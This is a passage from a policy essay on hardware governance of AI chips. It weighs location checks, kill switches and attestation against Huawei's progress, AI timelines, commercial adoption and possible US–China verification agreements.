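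In work that Ansari cites, Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warn that intrusive controls on computing power could also infringe civil liberties and entrench inequalities of power. A location check reveals little about what a customer does, but a chip that reports on its owner's work would handle much more sensitive information and could leak it if badly secured.

### Whether pressure helps rivals

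Another objection is that pressing buyers to accept governance features will speed up work on alternatives, and the long time needed to develop the features makes this worse. If a government announced in 2027 that all Western chips would need an operating licence from 2030, Huawei's customers would have three years to prepare, and every other government would have a reason to pay for a substitute.

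Like the bans on Nvidia's chips, these preparations would probably improve Huawei's software more than they would increase the number of Ascend chips it can make.

Location checks are much less likely to provoke this response, because they put little burden on honest buyers and no one can use them to switch off a data centre. A government could therefore introduce them at once and research stronger features without committing itself to requiring them. The Chip Security Act would do little to reassure buyers who suspect that location checks are only the first step, because it doesn't forbid kill switches, though it doesn't call for them either.

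### AI may move faster than both

All of these schedules depend on the early 2030s being soon enough. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote in January 2024, almost three years ago, that highly effective controls could be acutely needed within several years if AI kept improving at its recent pace. Rehman considers even the first deadline in the Chip Security Act, the end of 2027, dangerously late, and notes that some of the later deadlines fall after Rehman's own forecast for the arrival of very powerful AI.

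If Rehman is right, hardened features that are ready in 2028 at the earliest can't affect the training of the first such systems. Governments would have to rely on measures available in 2027, including location checks, inspections, cloud companies' records and the November 2026 rule on remote access. How long stronger features take to spread would matter more than Huawei's progress, because the important models would come first.

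Stronger features could still be useful afterwards. Running a powerful model for millions of users, or as a large number of agents, takes many chips, and newer chips will do most of that work within a few years of going on sale. A government might also find it easier to win support for strict features after a serious incident, but it could act quickly only if engineers had already designed and tested them. Even people who expect AI to advance very fast therefore have a reason to fund the research.

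AI could also shorten the research. The estimate of 18 months to four years dates from January 2024, and designing and testing security hardware involves a lot of code that AI tools can now help write. Manufacturing new chips and replacing old ones would still take years.

### What could outlast the lead

Governed chips would keep their features after Huawei caught up, but buyers could stop choosing them. New ungoverned chips would then dilute the governed ones, just as new governed chips dilute old ungoverned ones. If every chip sold from then on were ungoverned and sales kept growing by a factor of 2.1 a year, governed chips would fall to 48 percent of all computing power sold to date after one year and 11 percent after three.

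That is an extreme case, because not every customer would switch at once. But a feature that benefits only the seller's government does need continuing leverage. If the only penalty were losing access to new Western chips, owners who no longer needed them might also stop answering location checks on the chips they already had. An operating licence would last longer, since the chip itself enforces it, but it would cover only the chips already sold.

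Features that help the buyer have a better chance of being widely adopted. Aarne, Fist and Withers point out that phones, games and Google's data centres already use the same kinds of mechanisms to stop unauthorised software, cheating and attacks. A cloud company could offer attestation to customers who want proof that nobody can copy their models. It would then have a reason to demand attestation from Huawei as well, and the feature could become normal across the industry.

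Location checks could also have commercial uses, which may be why Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence as a management tool. Large companies want an accurate inventory, and lenders who accept AI chips as collateral would presumably like to know that the chips haven't moved. These benefits are probably too small to make a customer choose one brand of chip over another, but they might be enough to keep a customer from switching the feature off.

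Shared standards would strengthen this effect. CNAS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish technical standards and reference designs, and wants the US government to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If cloud customers, insurers and regulators in many countries relied on the same kind of attestation, a chip without it would be harder to sell even if it was just as fast. A standard that other countries helped write would also look less like a tool of American policy. But the buyers most opposed to the features, such as governments that want full control of their data, would be least likely to care about the standard.

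An agreement under which Chinese chips carry the features too would remove the ungoverned alternative for new chips. The hardware would take up little space on Huawei's chips. One proposed design for an off-switch uses 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, or up to 400 million in total, about half a percent of the number in an H100. At the density of SMIC's N+3 process, they would take up about 3.5 square millimetres of an Ascend 950, whose two dies cover about 800. Ansari thinks the blocks would have to be larger to resist attacks, but even several times that area would be a small part of the chip.

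Trust would be much harder to establish. Huawei designs its chips and SMIC makes them, so American officials would need a way to check that neither had left a hidden way to bypass the features. Chinese officials would have the same worry about Nvidia and TSMC. Both sides would need to inspect chips and data centres, as nuclear inspectors do with reactors and fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely, so an agreement that gave one government an off-switch for another's chips would go well beyond that precedent.

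Some researchers have suggested requiring approval from several governments before a large training run can start, so that no government could act alone. Nobody has built a working version, and its designers would have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when a government doesn't reply.

The American approach would also have to become reciprocal. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, and Beijing has little reason to put trackers in its own chips while those in American data centres have none.

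The lead affects when such an agreement is possible. While Chinese companies are short of computing power, Washington can offer Beijing access to better chips in return for taking part, as Belfield's proposed treaty would. That offer will lose value as Huawei's supply grows. Meanwhile, Washington will have more reason to want features on Ascend chips, because they will supply more of the world's computing power. The best time to negotiate may therefore come before the strongest features are ready. An agreement could begin with inspections and location checks and leave room to add the stronger features later.
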